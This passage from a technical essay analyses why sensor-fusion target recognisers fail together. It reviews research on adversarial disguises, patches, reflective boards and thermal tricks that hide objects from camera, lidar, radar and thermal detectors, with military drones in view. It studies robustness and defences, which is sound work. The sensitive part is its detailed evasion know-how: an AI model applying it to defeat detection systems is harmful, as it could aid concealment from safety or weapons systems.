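The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every case is equally hard, which is very unlikely.

Suppose that one scene in ten is hard, that each recogniser fails on half of the hard scenes, and that none fails on an easy one. Each then fails in 5% of scenes overall, so if failures were independent, two given recognisers would fail together in 0.25% of scenes. But even if their failures within the hard scenes are unrelated, they fail together in a quarter of those scenes, which is 2.5% of all scenes, or ten times as many. This holds even if separate teams design the recognisers without communicating.

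Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe such a pattern, because the chance of joint failure varies from case to case. A low average correlation might come from many easy scenes with no shared errors and a few in which every channel fails.

This explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to use methods that find different cases hard. Popov and Littlewood describe a later version of the model in which the designers must use different methods, A and B. The formula becomes:

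P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and two systems can then do better than independence predicts. The same is true of combining a camera with a thermal sensor. If the camera failed only in the dark, and the thermal sensor failed only when the afternoon sun had made the ground as warm as the vehicle, the two would never fail together. The case for mixing different kinds of sensor is therefore strong when the difficulties are natural.

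### The Uber crash

Different kinds of sensor can still depend on the same assumption in the software that interprets their data. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car had lidar, radar and cameras. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study of military AI, uses the crash to show that several recognisers can fail at once. According to the study, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the woman correctly, and a case that is unusual for one system may also be unusual for another. If most of the systems fail together, a majority vote among them fails too.

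The 2019 accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributes the failure to how the car's software classified the woman, not to its sensors. The system reported no sensor failure. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before, although she became visible on the camera recordings only about 2 seconds before. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With each new label it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

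The two accounts also differ on whether the car combined its sensor data. Zhang and colleagues infer from the timeline that it did not, and that it relied on each sensor's detections as they came in. According to the NTSB, the software did combine data from all three sensors, but gave priority to some sensors and to the most recent detections. The NTSB had Uber's own data, so its account is probably better. If it is right, the crash is closer to the students' shared mistakes than to three sensors failing at once, and a fourth sensor feeding the same software would have had the same problem. The safety driver was also there as a check, but was looking down for about five of the last six seconds.

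The sensors gave conflicting readings on whether the object was a vehicle or a bicycle, but two of them had detected something in the road more than five seconds before the crash. A rule that required agreement only on whether an object was there and where it was going could have worked. That would not be enough for a weapon, because its decision to attack depends on what the object is.

### A detection every 3.3 seconds

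A single camera can also provide repeated evidence by continuing to film. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue that hiding a moving vehicle from recognition software is harder than it seems. They estimate that even if a disguise worked 99% of the time, the software would correctly identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for a good algorithm to track it. This figure matches a camera filming at 30 frames a second, where a disguise that fails in 1% of frames fails 0.3 times a second. In a note, they add that the estimate assumes uncorrelated errors.

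The long-run average does not require the failures to be independent. If the disguise fails in 1% of frames, it fails on average once per 100 frames, however the failures are spread. But this average is of little use to someone trying to follow a particular vehicle, who needs to know the chance of at least one correct identification while the vehicle is on camera. That chance depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. If they are, the chance that the disguise works in all 300 frames of a ten-second video is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the software has a 95% chance of identifying the vehicle at least once. If the disguise works throughout 99 flights out of 100 and fails throughout the other one, it still works in 99% of frames, but the chance of identifying the vehicle on any given flight is only 1%.

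Successive frames are unlikely to be independent, because the vehicle's distance, its angle to the camera and the light on it hardly change in a thirtieth of a second. Zhang and colleagues' field trial supports this, since the effect of their patterns depended strongly on the drone's altitude. A drone at one height might therefore miss the vehicle in frame after frame, while a higher one might recognise it continuously. Depending on the conditions, the 3.3-second figure could be much too optimistic or much too pessimistic for the side doing the searching.

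To get more independent evidence from video, the system has to vary whatever the frames have in common. Waiting helps if the drone changes height or viewing angle in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues also suggest enlarging and shrinking each image and using separate models trained for different scales, reasoning that a pattern is very unlikely to work at all of them. This is sensible, but they did not test it against a pattern designed to fool all of those models.

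The estimate also leaves out false positives. If one correct frame is enough to report a tank, then a tractor that the software mistakes for a tank in 1% of frames will also set off a report every 3.3 seconds. Requiring several matching frames reduces these errors, but only if the frames are reasonably independent. More video does little against a good decoy, which looks much the same from one frame to the next.

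### When the opponent chooses the case

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the cases a system meets are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, which they called the usage distribution. Weather, terrain and traffic determine Q(x), the probability of case x. The rate at which two channels fail together in nature is the sum of Q(x) × θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) over all cases.

An opponent doesn't have to accept Q, and can look for the case where θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) is largest and arrange it every time. In the earlier example, two similar recognisers failed together in 2.5% of all scenes. If the opponent can always produce a hard scene, the recognisers fail together in 25% of scenes, even though neither has become any worse.

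The change could be even greater for the camera and the thermal sensor that never failed together in nature. Their record covers darkness and hot ground, but not an object made to mislead both sensors in good conditions, because nobody had built one when the engineers took their measurements. Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately built systems fail independently exactly when all cases are equally hard, apart from any set of cases whose total probability is zero. That exception is harmless in nature, where such cases effectively never occur, but a new kind of decoy can be one of them. Two channels could therefore pass every test of independence on natural scenes and still fail together whenever they meet that decoy.

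A defender of cross-checking could reasonably reply that opponents cannot produce whatever case they like, because matching every indicator is much harder than matching one. This argument is about difficulty rather than probability, and correlations measured on natural scenes do not show how difficult indicators are to fake together. Heat and outline might be unrelated among tractors and rocks yet easy for one workshop to imitate together, while faking two indicators that are closely correlated in nature might require quite different skills.

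More ordinary testing would not solve the problem. If three channels each fail once in 1,000 cases, independence predicts that all three will fail together once in a billion, and confirming that directly would take billions of trials. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be this reliable, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. They were concerned with accidental failures. Under attack there may not even be a stable rate to measure, because opponents improve their methods. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor and that using several would probably defeat them. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested a disguise that worked against a visible-light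 and a thermal detector in most cases. A useful test would have to count joint failures against deceptions designed by people who know about every channel, and testers would need to repeat it as those people learn.

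## How the rule for combining indicators decides what an attacker must do

The rule a system uses to combine indicators determines how many an opponent has to fake at once, and how many a real tank has to avoid matching to escape recognition.

### Any, majority or all

Suppose a system has n indicators, each of which either matches a tank or does not, and accepts an object as a tank if at least k of them match. A decoy has to match k indicators. A real tank escapes if at most k − 1 match, so concealment has to suppress n − k + 1. The table gives these counts for three indicators. Its last two columns show how each rule would perform without deception if each indicator matched 90% of tanks and 10% of other objects, and the indicators' errors were conditionally independent.

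| Rule | Decoy must match | Concealment must suppress | Tanks accepted | Other objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one (k = 1) | 1 | 3 | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Majority (k = 2) | 2 | 2 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three (k = 3) | 3 | 1 | 72.9% | 0.1% |

The two counts always add up to n + 1, which is four here. If the rule requires a decoy to match one more indicator, a real tank can therefore escape by suppressing one fewer. Requiring all three indicators is the strictest cross-check, but a tank that defeats any one of them escapes, and the system misses more than a quarter of tanks even when nobody is hiding them. This rule may be acceptable for a weapon whose false positives kill people, but it would be a poor choice for a ship's defence against missiles, where one miss could sink the ship.

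Adding indicators is the only way to raise both the number a decoy must match and the number an attacker must suppress to hide a real target. With five indicators and a rule that requires three to match (k = 3), both numbers are three. But the extra indicators help only if each takes separate effort to fake.

The counts also treat all indicators as equally hard to fake, which is unlikely. Suppose the effort needed, in arbitrary units, is as follows.

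| | Outline | Heat | Radar echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to imitate | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Effort to suppress | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An opponent will choose the combination that works with the least effort. If all three indicators must match, a decoy takes 14 units of effort and concealment takes 2. Under a majority rule, a decoy takes 4 and concealment takes 6. The radar echo is by far the hardest indicator to imitate, but under a majority rule it does not stop decoys, because a decoy can match the other two instead. The two-out-of-three rule of the SMArt 155 shell has the same weakness.

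A better rule for these numbers would require the radar echo and at least one of the other indicators. A decoy would then take 11 units of effort, almost three times as much as before. Concealment would still take 6, since suppressing both outline and heat takes less effort than suppressing the radar echo. The rule works only because the radar echo is hard to suppress as well as hard to fake. If hiding it took 1 unit instead of 8, concealment would also take only 1.

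### Weights and scores

Many systems add up weighted evidence instead of counting matches. Suppose three indicators have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and an object passes if its matches add up to at least 0.5. The first indicator alone then decides every case. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, any two matches are enough, which is a majority rule. So an attacker may need to deceive only one of a system's three sensors, depending on weights that its users may never see. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this has happened in Baidu's Apollo, a self-driving system that combines separate results from its sensors. Attacks on its lidar alone have succeeded, which the paper attributes to the greater weight that Apollo gives to lidar.

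The counts mean even less when each channel gives a confidence score. If the average of three scores has to reach 0.7, scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 are enough, even though the third score indicates that the object is almost certainly not a tank. The attacker can also raise all three scores a little instead of flipping any channel completely.

Scores without an upper limit are worse, because one spoofed channel can outweigh the others. For example, an object may be as likely as not to be a tank before the channels report. Two channels each give evidence of 10 to 1 against, but the attacker has driven the third to a million to 1 in favour. Multiplying these likelihood ratios gives odds of 10,000 to 1 that the object is a tank. If each channel's evidence is capped at about 100 to 1, the limit for a report with a 1% chance of being false, the combined odds are even. That is a probability of 0.5,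 so the object fails at a threshold of 0.8.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, show how badly averaging can do when scores have no upper limit. One of their models identified actions in kitchen videos from images, motion and sound. It averaged the three channels' raw scores and named the right verb in 56.8% of clips. Attacking any one channel cut this to 0.4% or less. In a strict majority vote, the attacked channel would have had only one vote of three, so it could not have overturned the other two when they agreed.

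### Attacks on one channel of a fused model

When a network fuses channels at the data or feature level, the channels produce no separate votes to count, so researchers have to test whether an intact channel protects against an attack on another.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked AVOD, an open-source detector that locates vehicles and people using a camera and lidar. They had full knowledge of the model and digitally altered only the images in 3,000 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Although the lidar data still contained every vehicle, the attack hid vehicles from the detector with a success rate of 94.17%, and pedestrians and cyclists with a success rate of 97.11%.

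The researchers also made the detector report vehicles that did not exist, with a success rate of 89.1%, even after discarding every candidate location where the lidar had measured nothing. That filter is a simple cross-check, but it tests only whether something is there, not whether it is shaped like a vehicle. However, inventing a vehicle took more than four times as much image distortion as hiding one.

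To test whether AVOD simply relied on the camera, Park and colleagues paired every image from 600 scenes with every lidar recording from the same scenes, which gave 360,000 mostly mismatched pairs. In 91% of cases, the detector placed its boxes where the lidar data put the objects. So AVOD usually followed the lidar when an ordinary image contradicted it, but not when an attacker had prepared the image. A designer who ran only this test could easily have concluded that the camera posed little risk.

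Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness in six newer models that fuse camera and lidar data. They used nuScenes, another collection of driving recordings, and again had full knowledge of each model. They tested printed patterns that appeared in the camera image and left the lidar data unchanged. One attack, meant to hide a single object, worked on all six models. It cut the object's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 needed to count as a detection. The models still detected other objects as well as before.

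Another attack aimed to hide everything near the pattern. It lowered mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.824 to 0.353 in one model and from 0.886 to 0.553 in a second. In the other four models, mean average precision changed by less than 2%.

Most of these tests were digital simulations. In one partly physical test, the researchers photographed three people with a printed pattern in view and inserted the photographs into 30 frames of recorded data. The pattern lowered the people's average detection score from 0.672 to 0.217. But the lidar data came from the original recording, so no lidar scanned the printed pattern. The test is therefore good evidence that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but weaker evidence that it would fool the detection system on a moving vehicle with both sensors running.

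Lidar is also vulnerable to spoofing. Li and colleagues describe a 2022 attack that spoofed only the lidar, without inside knowledge of the software. It compromised all eight detection algorithms its developers tested, including those that fuse sensor data.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* compares five models while disturbing one sensor at a time. The disturbances are fairly crude, such as blurring the image or deleting radar points, and the researchers did not tailor them to any model. The mildest vertical blur still cut one detector's accuracy from 0.363 to 0.290 and made another model's distance errors three and a half times as large. Deleting 70% of the radar points had little effect on detection, lowering accuracy from 0.380 to 0.370 in a model that the blur had also affected.

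False radar data does little harm because the radar has little influence on the detectors. They typically use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that fit those proposals, so they never check the camera against the radar. Accurate radar data can therefore do little to correct a false image.

### Why an intact channel may not help

Cheng and colleagues explain the problem with a simplified network. Suppose it combines a camera feature a and a lidar feature b into

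c = w₁a + w₂b

where w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. If an attacker changes a by some amount Δ, then c changes by w₁Δ, whatever the value of b. The lidar contributes exactly what it did before, but nothing in the formula compares the two. Later layers use c, so the error can spread through the rest of the network.

A large network could learn to compare its inputs, but ordinary training does little to encourage this. A linear example in Kim and Ghosh's *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) can be adapted to show why. Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the same vehicle, and a model estimates it as g₁x₁ + g₂x₂, with g₁ + g₂ = 1. When both sensors work, x₁ and x₂ are equal and every choice of weights gives the right answer, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 do no better on the training data than weights of 0.05 and 0.95. But if an attacker adds 100 metres to x₂, the evenly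 weighted model is wrong by 50 metres and the other by 95.

Kim and Ghosh note that a standard least-squares fit would choose equal weights here, so lopsided weights are possible but not inevitable. But equal weights only halve the error. To detect the error, the model would have to check whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and they never do in the training data. Real sensors are noisier, but training only on genuine scenes still gives a network few examples of a channel that strongly indicates the wrong answer.

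The camera may add little in return for this risk. For the model whose accuracy fell to 0.353, Cheng and colleagues report a score of 0.649 on standard data with lidar alone and 0.679 with both sensors. Adding the camera raised the score by 0.03 but exposed the model to attacks that would not have affected a lidar-only detector.

### Evidence in favour of fusion

A single sensor is not necessarily safer, since an attacker may be able to choose which one to deceive. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built four detectors from the same basic network. One used the camera, one used lidar, and two fused both. On unaltered scenes from Waymo's driving recordings, the camera detector scored 0.322 and the lidar detector 0.238. Early fusion, which merges the data at the input, scored 0.361, and late fusion, which merges features the network has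 extracted separately, scored 0.350.

When an attack targeted one channel, the fused models were usually more robust than the detector that relied on that channel alone. Early fusion was clearly better than late fusion when the attacker could alter the whole image, but the difference was almost negligible in the other tests. The main test used only 202 scenes, though the results on KITTI were similar.

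Cheng and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Their attack on a single object cut its score by 90% in a camera-only model and by an average of 79% in the fused models. Fusion helped, but not enough to keep the object detectable, so a fused model can be more robust than a camera-only one and still fail nearly every time.

Yang and colleagues found less benefit from fusion. On their harder tasks, ordinary fused models did not do significantly better under attack than single-input models. Differences in attack strength may explain part of the disagreement. In their vehicle-detection tests, Yang and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels. Wang and colleagues used a limit of 2 in training and found that every model did badly under very strong attacks. The protection fusion offers may well be useful against small disturbances but disappear as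 they grow.

The network that processes each channel also matters. The two models that failed to detect any object near the pattern processed images with transformers, which combine information from the whole picture. At least three of the four unaffected models used convolutional networks, which concentrate on small neighbourhoods of pixels. When Cheng and colleagues retrained one of the vulnerable models with a convolutional network, the areas where it was sensitive to changes shrank towards the objects. An engineer who compares only early and late fusion could therefore miss an important cause of failure.

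Comparing architectures fairly requires testing them all under the same attacks. *Unity is Strength?* (2024) benchmarks seven fused and five single-sensor detectors, using five kinds of attack on lidar and six on cameras, all modeled on physical interference with the sensors.

### Training for attacks on one channel

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, but it can make fused models worse. After Wang and colleagues trained the early-fusion detector on attacked images, its accuracy on unaltered scenes fell from 0.361 to 0.200. The detector also became much more vulnerable to lidar attacks and more vulnerable to all but very strong image attacks. Training on attacks confined to the area around each car did less damage. Training on attacks against both channels together brought a slight improvement.

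Kim and Ghosh designed a training method specifically for faults in one sensor. For each training scene, it adds noise to one sensor at a time and adjusts the model to do better on whichever version gave the worst result:

loss = the largest of L(y, f(x₁ + ε₁, x₂)) and L(y, f(x₁, x₂ + ε₂))

Here f is the model, y the correct answer, L the size of the error, and ε₁ and ε₂ the noise. This discourages the model from depending too much on either sensor. When random noise corrupted the sensor that mattered more, the method raised AVOD's accuracy on easily visible cars from 47% to 72%, while accuracy on clean data stayed at 76%. The method assumes that only one of the two sensors is corrupted at a time, and it doesn't explicitly compare them. Kim and Ghosh also developed a fusion layer that learns which features from each sensor to mix, instead of averaging them.

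Random noise is a much easier test than a deliberate attack. Park and colleagues tested both ideas, and two forms of additional training, against their own attacks on AVOD. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defence | Hiding a vehicle | Creating a false vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 89% |
| Training on distorted images, such as fog and snow | 92% | 85% |
| Kim and Ghosh's training method | 87% | 81% |
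| The same method with their fusion layer | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Training on bad weather hardly helped, which supports distinguishing natural robustness from resistance to attack. The fusion layer more than halved the success rate of attacks that created false vehicles but did much less against attacks that hid vehicles, so a defence can look good or bad depending on which error its developers measure. Adversarial training did best against attacks that hid vehicles, but most of them still worked, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered scenes.

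### Training a model to compare its channels

Yang and colleagues built a defence that is much closer to a real cross-check. They added a small network that takes the features from every channel and estimates which one, if any, does not fit the others. The model then gives most weight to a version of the fused result that leaves out the suspect channel. Both parts train on examples in which the researchers attacked one channel.

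For vehicle detection on KITTI, the three channels were a colour image, a depth map from lidar and a depth map computed from a pair of cameras. The table gives average precision for cars, in per cent.

| Model | No attack | Image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Camera depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Fusion with comparison | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |

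The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the defence, so the defence did not depend on secrecy. The comparison recovered almost all of the accuracy that ordinary fusion lost, but it lowered accuracy on normal data by 3 points. This is probably the best evidence that learned fusion can cross-check its channels if developers train it to.

On KITTI, the added network identified the attacked channel in 93% to 98% of cases. On the kitchen videos, it did so in 73% to 89% of cases, and it recognised that no channel was under attack only 67% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, since the KITTI channels largely describe the same things, while the sound of a kitchen reveals little about what the image should contain.

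This can be compatible with the case for independent indicators. An effective cross-check needs channels that measure the same property but fail for different reasons, such as two ways of measuring distance. Heat and outline are less suitable because they can disagree about a parked tank without either being wrong.

Yang and colleagues assume that at most one of three or more channels is corrupted. Like a majority vote, their comparison can fail if two of three channels are wrong in the same way. In their vehicle test, the colour image and one of the depth maps both come from cameras, so a physical object that misleads the cameras could corrupt two of the three channels. The researchers digitally altered one input at a time, and they leave physical attacks and attacks on several channels to future work.

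Newer proposals have not clearly gone beyond this. The camera and radar comparison from October 2026 outlines a system that would estimate each sensor's reliability, measure how far the two disagree and give more weight to the more reliable one. The design is based on experiments in which one of the two sensors was corrupted, and the researchers have not tested the system itself. Li and colleagues list a 2026 defence by El-Fatyany for fused detectors, which moderates the inputs at run time instead of retraining the model. They also list a 2025 attack called DejaVu that puts the channels out of sync. A comparison would have to allow for that, since two accurate measurements from different moments can disagree about a moving vehicle.

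An attacker who knows about the comparison can also try to satisfy it. Khan (2026) simulated such an attack in *Cross-Modal Phantom* by inserting matching signs of the same false object into camera and lidar data.

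## One object that deceives several sensors

If a single object can deceive both a camera and a lidar, an attacker doesn't need to coordinate a separate attack on each. People often expect several sensors to be harder to deceive than one because each seems to need its own trick. Stickers can mislead a camera but hardly change the lidar data, and as of 2021 nobody had shown that laser pulses aimed at a lidar would also fool a car's camera software. An attacker who combined the two would have to make both work on the same object at the same moment.

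### Shape, surface and temperature

An object has a shape, a surface and a temperature, and each sensor responds to some of these.

| Sensor | Shape | Surface | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Outline and shading | Colour and texture | No effect |
| Lidar | Distance to each point | How much of the laser pulse returns | No effect |
| Radar | Direction and strength of the echo | How well the material reflects radio waves | No effect |
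| Thermal camera | Outline | How readily the surface gives off heat | Strong effect |

Changing an object's shape can therefore alter the data from all four sensors, and changing its surface can alter both the visible and thermal images.

A thermal camera measures radiation rather than temperature itself, and the power that a surface emits per square metre is

j = εσT⁴

T is the absolute temperature, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, a property of the surface that runs from 0 to 1. Halving the emissivity of a surface at 27°C reduces its emission as much as cooling it to about −21°C would. The difference in a thermal image is usually smaller, because a surface that emits less also reflects more heat from its surroundings, but two surfaces at the same temperature can look quite different. The choice of material also affects colour as well as emissivity.

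The earlier comparison of combination rules overstates the attacker's total effort if one change to the object alters two indicators, because it adds up the effort of faking each one. Such a change also gives the indicators a common cause of error, which tests on ordinary objects would not reveal. An object that exploits this may be hard to design, since a shape that hides something from lidar will not usually hide it from a camera too. Experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can do it.

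### Camera and lidar

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, were the first to try using one object to deceive self-driving software that combines camera and lidar data. They tested detectors from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, with full knowledge of how the detectors worked. Both systems analyse camera and lidar data separately, then combine the results by fixed rules. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the camera and lidar detectors both missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their results could have recovered it.

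The researchers altered the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a ride-on toy car, and digitally inserted each into 100 recorded road scenes in which the detectors always found the unaltered object. They tested four versions of the system, each pairing one of two camera detectors with one of two lidar detectors. The altered cone and bench escaped detection in every scene, and the toy car did so in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the version.

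The alterations moved points on the surface by only a few centimetres, and 105 people in an online survey generally thought the altered cone looked as innocent as a normal one. Random deformation of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. Ordinary wear would therefore rarely cause this failure, and testing the system on battered cones would give a manufacturer little warning of it.

The physical evidence is thinner. The researchers drove a car with a lidar around a 75-centimetre cube, and the lidar detector found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108. They then lost access to the car, so they tested the camera and lidar together only in a laboratory, with a small printed cone on a model road. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. With a different lidar detector, which the cone was not designed to fool, the system missed it at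 17 of 20. But the system also missed an unaltered cone at some positions. Excluding those positions, it missed the altered cone at 18 of 19 in the first test and 14 of 16 in the second.

Toy cars designed to evade one version of the system also evaded the other versions about 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the six possible pairs of versions shared a camera or lidar detector. Even so, Cao and colleagues had shown that a single object can sometimes deceive different sensors.

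A network that fuses features may fail even if the object misleads mainly one channel. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated a rooftop object, using the same one for every vehicle in a data set. They counted an attack as successful if it hid the vehicle or made the detector report one that did not exist. The table gives the results for the larger of their two data sets, which contained 77,818 vehicles.

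| What the object exploited | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random shape and colours) | 9.2% |
| Lidar channel | 15.3% |
| Camera channel | 49.6% |
| Both channels | 49.8% |

The object appeared in both the camera and the lidar data in every test, and only its design changed. Designing it to exploit both sensors was almost no more effective than designing it to exploit the camera alone, though the gain was larger on the smaller data set, from 28.4% to 34.7%. Most of the failures therefore came from image features, as in the single-channel attacks on fused networks, and the lidar data did not correct them.

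The camera still helped against attacks on the lidar. When the object exploited the lidar, a lidar-only detector failed in 32.6% of cases, compared with 15.3% for the fused detector. But adding the camera also gave the attacker a better target than the lidar.

Training on such objects, together with a filter for the image features, reduced the attack's overall success rate from 49.8% to 10.8%. Accuracy on normal scenes hardly changed. The rate of hidden vehicles fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the rate of false ones fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the way the detector matches lidar points to pixels. Objects far apart on the road can be next to each other in the image, so a pattern on one vehicle can affect how the detector processes lidar points a long way behind it. False vehicles would be the more serious error for a weapon that attacks what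 it detects.

### Adding radar

Adding radar can help, because colours and printed patterns have no effect on it. However, *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes small boards that affect lidar, camera and radar by reflection, without transmitting anything. For comparison, the researchers also simulated a roof-mounted object from earlier research that targets only the camera and lidar. The camera detector found the car in 1% of scenes and the lidar detector in 51%, but the radar found it every time. Because the researchers counted a car as detected if any of the three sensors found it, the object's success rate was zero.

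In road tests, two drones carried a pair of the boards, with a total area of about a quarter of a square metre, while a test car drove towards a car ahead of it.

| | Normal conditions (343 frames) | With the boards (351 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar found the car | 97% | 4% |
| Camera found the car | 99% | 7% |
| Radar found the car | 100% | 0% |

At least one sensor found the car in 10% of the frames with boards, so the attack succeeded in 90%. The attack was less reliable at close range. The system never detected the car from more than 15 metres away, but detected it in 24% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. When the researchers passed these detections to Apollo's planning software, the software did not stop the self-driving vehicle in time.

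The boards therefore defeated even a rule that treats any one indicator as enough, which is the hardest kind of rule to hide from. But the attackers had considerable advantages, because they knew the software, chose the two road scenes and prepared the boards for them. The radar detector was also simple. It reported an object whenever the echo rose above a threshold, so weakening the echo was enough to defeat it. A much lower threshold would not help, because the radar would then report trees and lamp posts.

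In a simulation of 100 scenes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time. Retraining the system to rely less on the places where such boards have the most effect cut the success rate to 50%. The researchers also tested six learned fusion models, whose detection rates fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues also estimated how much each sensor contributed to the fused result. In a system that combines final decisions, lidar contributed 37%, the camera 35% and radar 28%. The learned models relied much more heavily on one sensor. One that fused camera and radar depended on radar for 99% of its result, and another that fused lidar and radar depended on lidar for 90%. A specification sheet would list both as two-sensor systems, but an attacker could mostly ignore the second sensor. Combining final decisions gave better protection against an attack on a single sensor, but not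 against an object that deceived all three.

The earlier object failed completely against a working radar, but within a few years researchers had one that deceived radar as well. So a new sensor may protect well against existing deceptions but much less against those that opponents design after it enters service.

### Visible light and heat

Many drones carry both visible-light and thermal cameras, so this combination is probably the closest to the military problem. Zhu and colleagues, who are not the team that tested radar, published the most thorough physical experiment on it in May 2026. They made clothing with a pattern designed to hide the wearer from both cameras, and they had full knowledge of the detectors when they designed it.

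Five volunteers, in groups of two to four, wore either the disguise, ordinary clothes, or clothes with a random pattern. The researchers filmed them indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. They recorded 116 videos and extracted 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images. The table shows how often each detector missed a person.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Disguise | Disguise in simulation |
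|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-level fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% | 100.0% |
| Feature-level fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% | 100.0% |
| Decision-level fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% | 99.8% |
| Visible light only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% | 98.8% |
| Thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% | 99.4% |

The random pattern made little difference, so the effect came from the particular design and not just from unusual clothing. An earlier type of visible-thermal patch, which volunteers held in front of them, raised the miss rates only to between 21% and 33%.

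The disguise's average success rate fell from 99.6% in simulation to 71.0% in reality. This drop understates how much the simulation overestimated the disguise, because the 71.0% includes people whom the detectors would have missed anyway. The simulation also overestimated the detectors, which missed people in ordinary clothing at most 0.4% of the time in simulation but 9% to 20% of the time with real cameras. Compared with ordinary clothing, the disguise increased the average miss rate by about 99 percentage points in simulation and about 57 in reality.

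The disguise evaded the fused detectors more often than the single-sensor ones, but the fused detectors also missed more people in ordinary clothes. Compared with ordinary clothes, the disguise raised the miss rate by 57 to 64 percentage points for the fused detectors and by 52 to 53 for the single-sensor ones. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that fusion protected against this disguise. It also cannot show whether fusion made detection worse, because the single-sensor detectors used a different and newer network.

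In simulation, the researchers also tested patterns on detectors they had not designed them for, and success rates varied widely. A pattern for the data-level fusion detector evaded another detector of that type 95.4% of the time, but the decision-level one only 11.2% of the time. Patterns for any of the three fused detectors evaded the pair of separate visible and thermal detectors at most 1.0% of the time. The pattern for the separate pair evaded the fused detectors 38% to 86% of the time.

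This suggests that running a differently designed detector on the same images and comparing the results would be an easy precaution, but it might not work for long. When the researchers designed one pattern against all four systems together, it evaded each of them at least 96% of the time in simulation. It also evaded four other systems that it was not designed against 76% to 99% of the time. An attacker who does not know which detector the enemy uses can therefore prepare against several likely ones.

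Zhu and colleagues also tested the attack against five general defences, including adversarial training and image compression, and three recent ones designed specifically for object detectors. The attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time against each.

Two later studies report high success rates without any physical test. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (August 2026) reported success rates of 64% to 86% on three collections of visible and infrared images, and about 57% across simulated environments such as snow and desert, but they rendered every patch digitally. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (September 2026) reported 57% to 87% on four collections, but they estimated the patch's infrared appearance from data and edited the infrared images to move the target away from its visible position. Judging by the clothing experiment, real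 objects would probably do considerably worse.

### When other heat sources mislead the thermal camera

A hot object near the target can also make a thermal camera fail. In *The Heat is On*, presented in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues traced this failure to three steps between the scene and the final image.

- **Contrast adjustment.** The camera has to compress a wide range of heat readings into a much smaller range of brightness levels. A very hot object can take up so much of that range that a person fades into the background.
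- **Calibration.** The camera corrects its pixels every few minutes for gradual drift. If a heat source stays in view, the camera may treat its heat as drift and subtract it, which leaves an afterimage once the source has gone.
- **The lens.** Strong heat can reflect inside the lens and produce a ghost image elsewhere in the picture.

The first of these hides real people, and the other two can make people appear where there are none. The researchers used a commercial heat lamp, but they note that sunlight and vehicle exhausts can also leave afterimages. Fires and burning vehicles might do the same on a battlefield, although the researchers did not test this.

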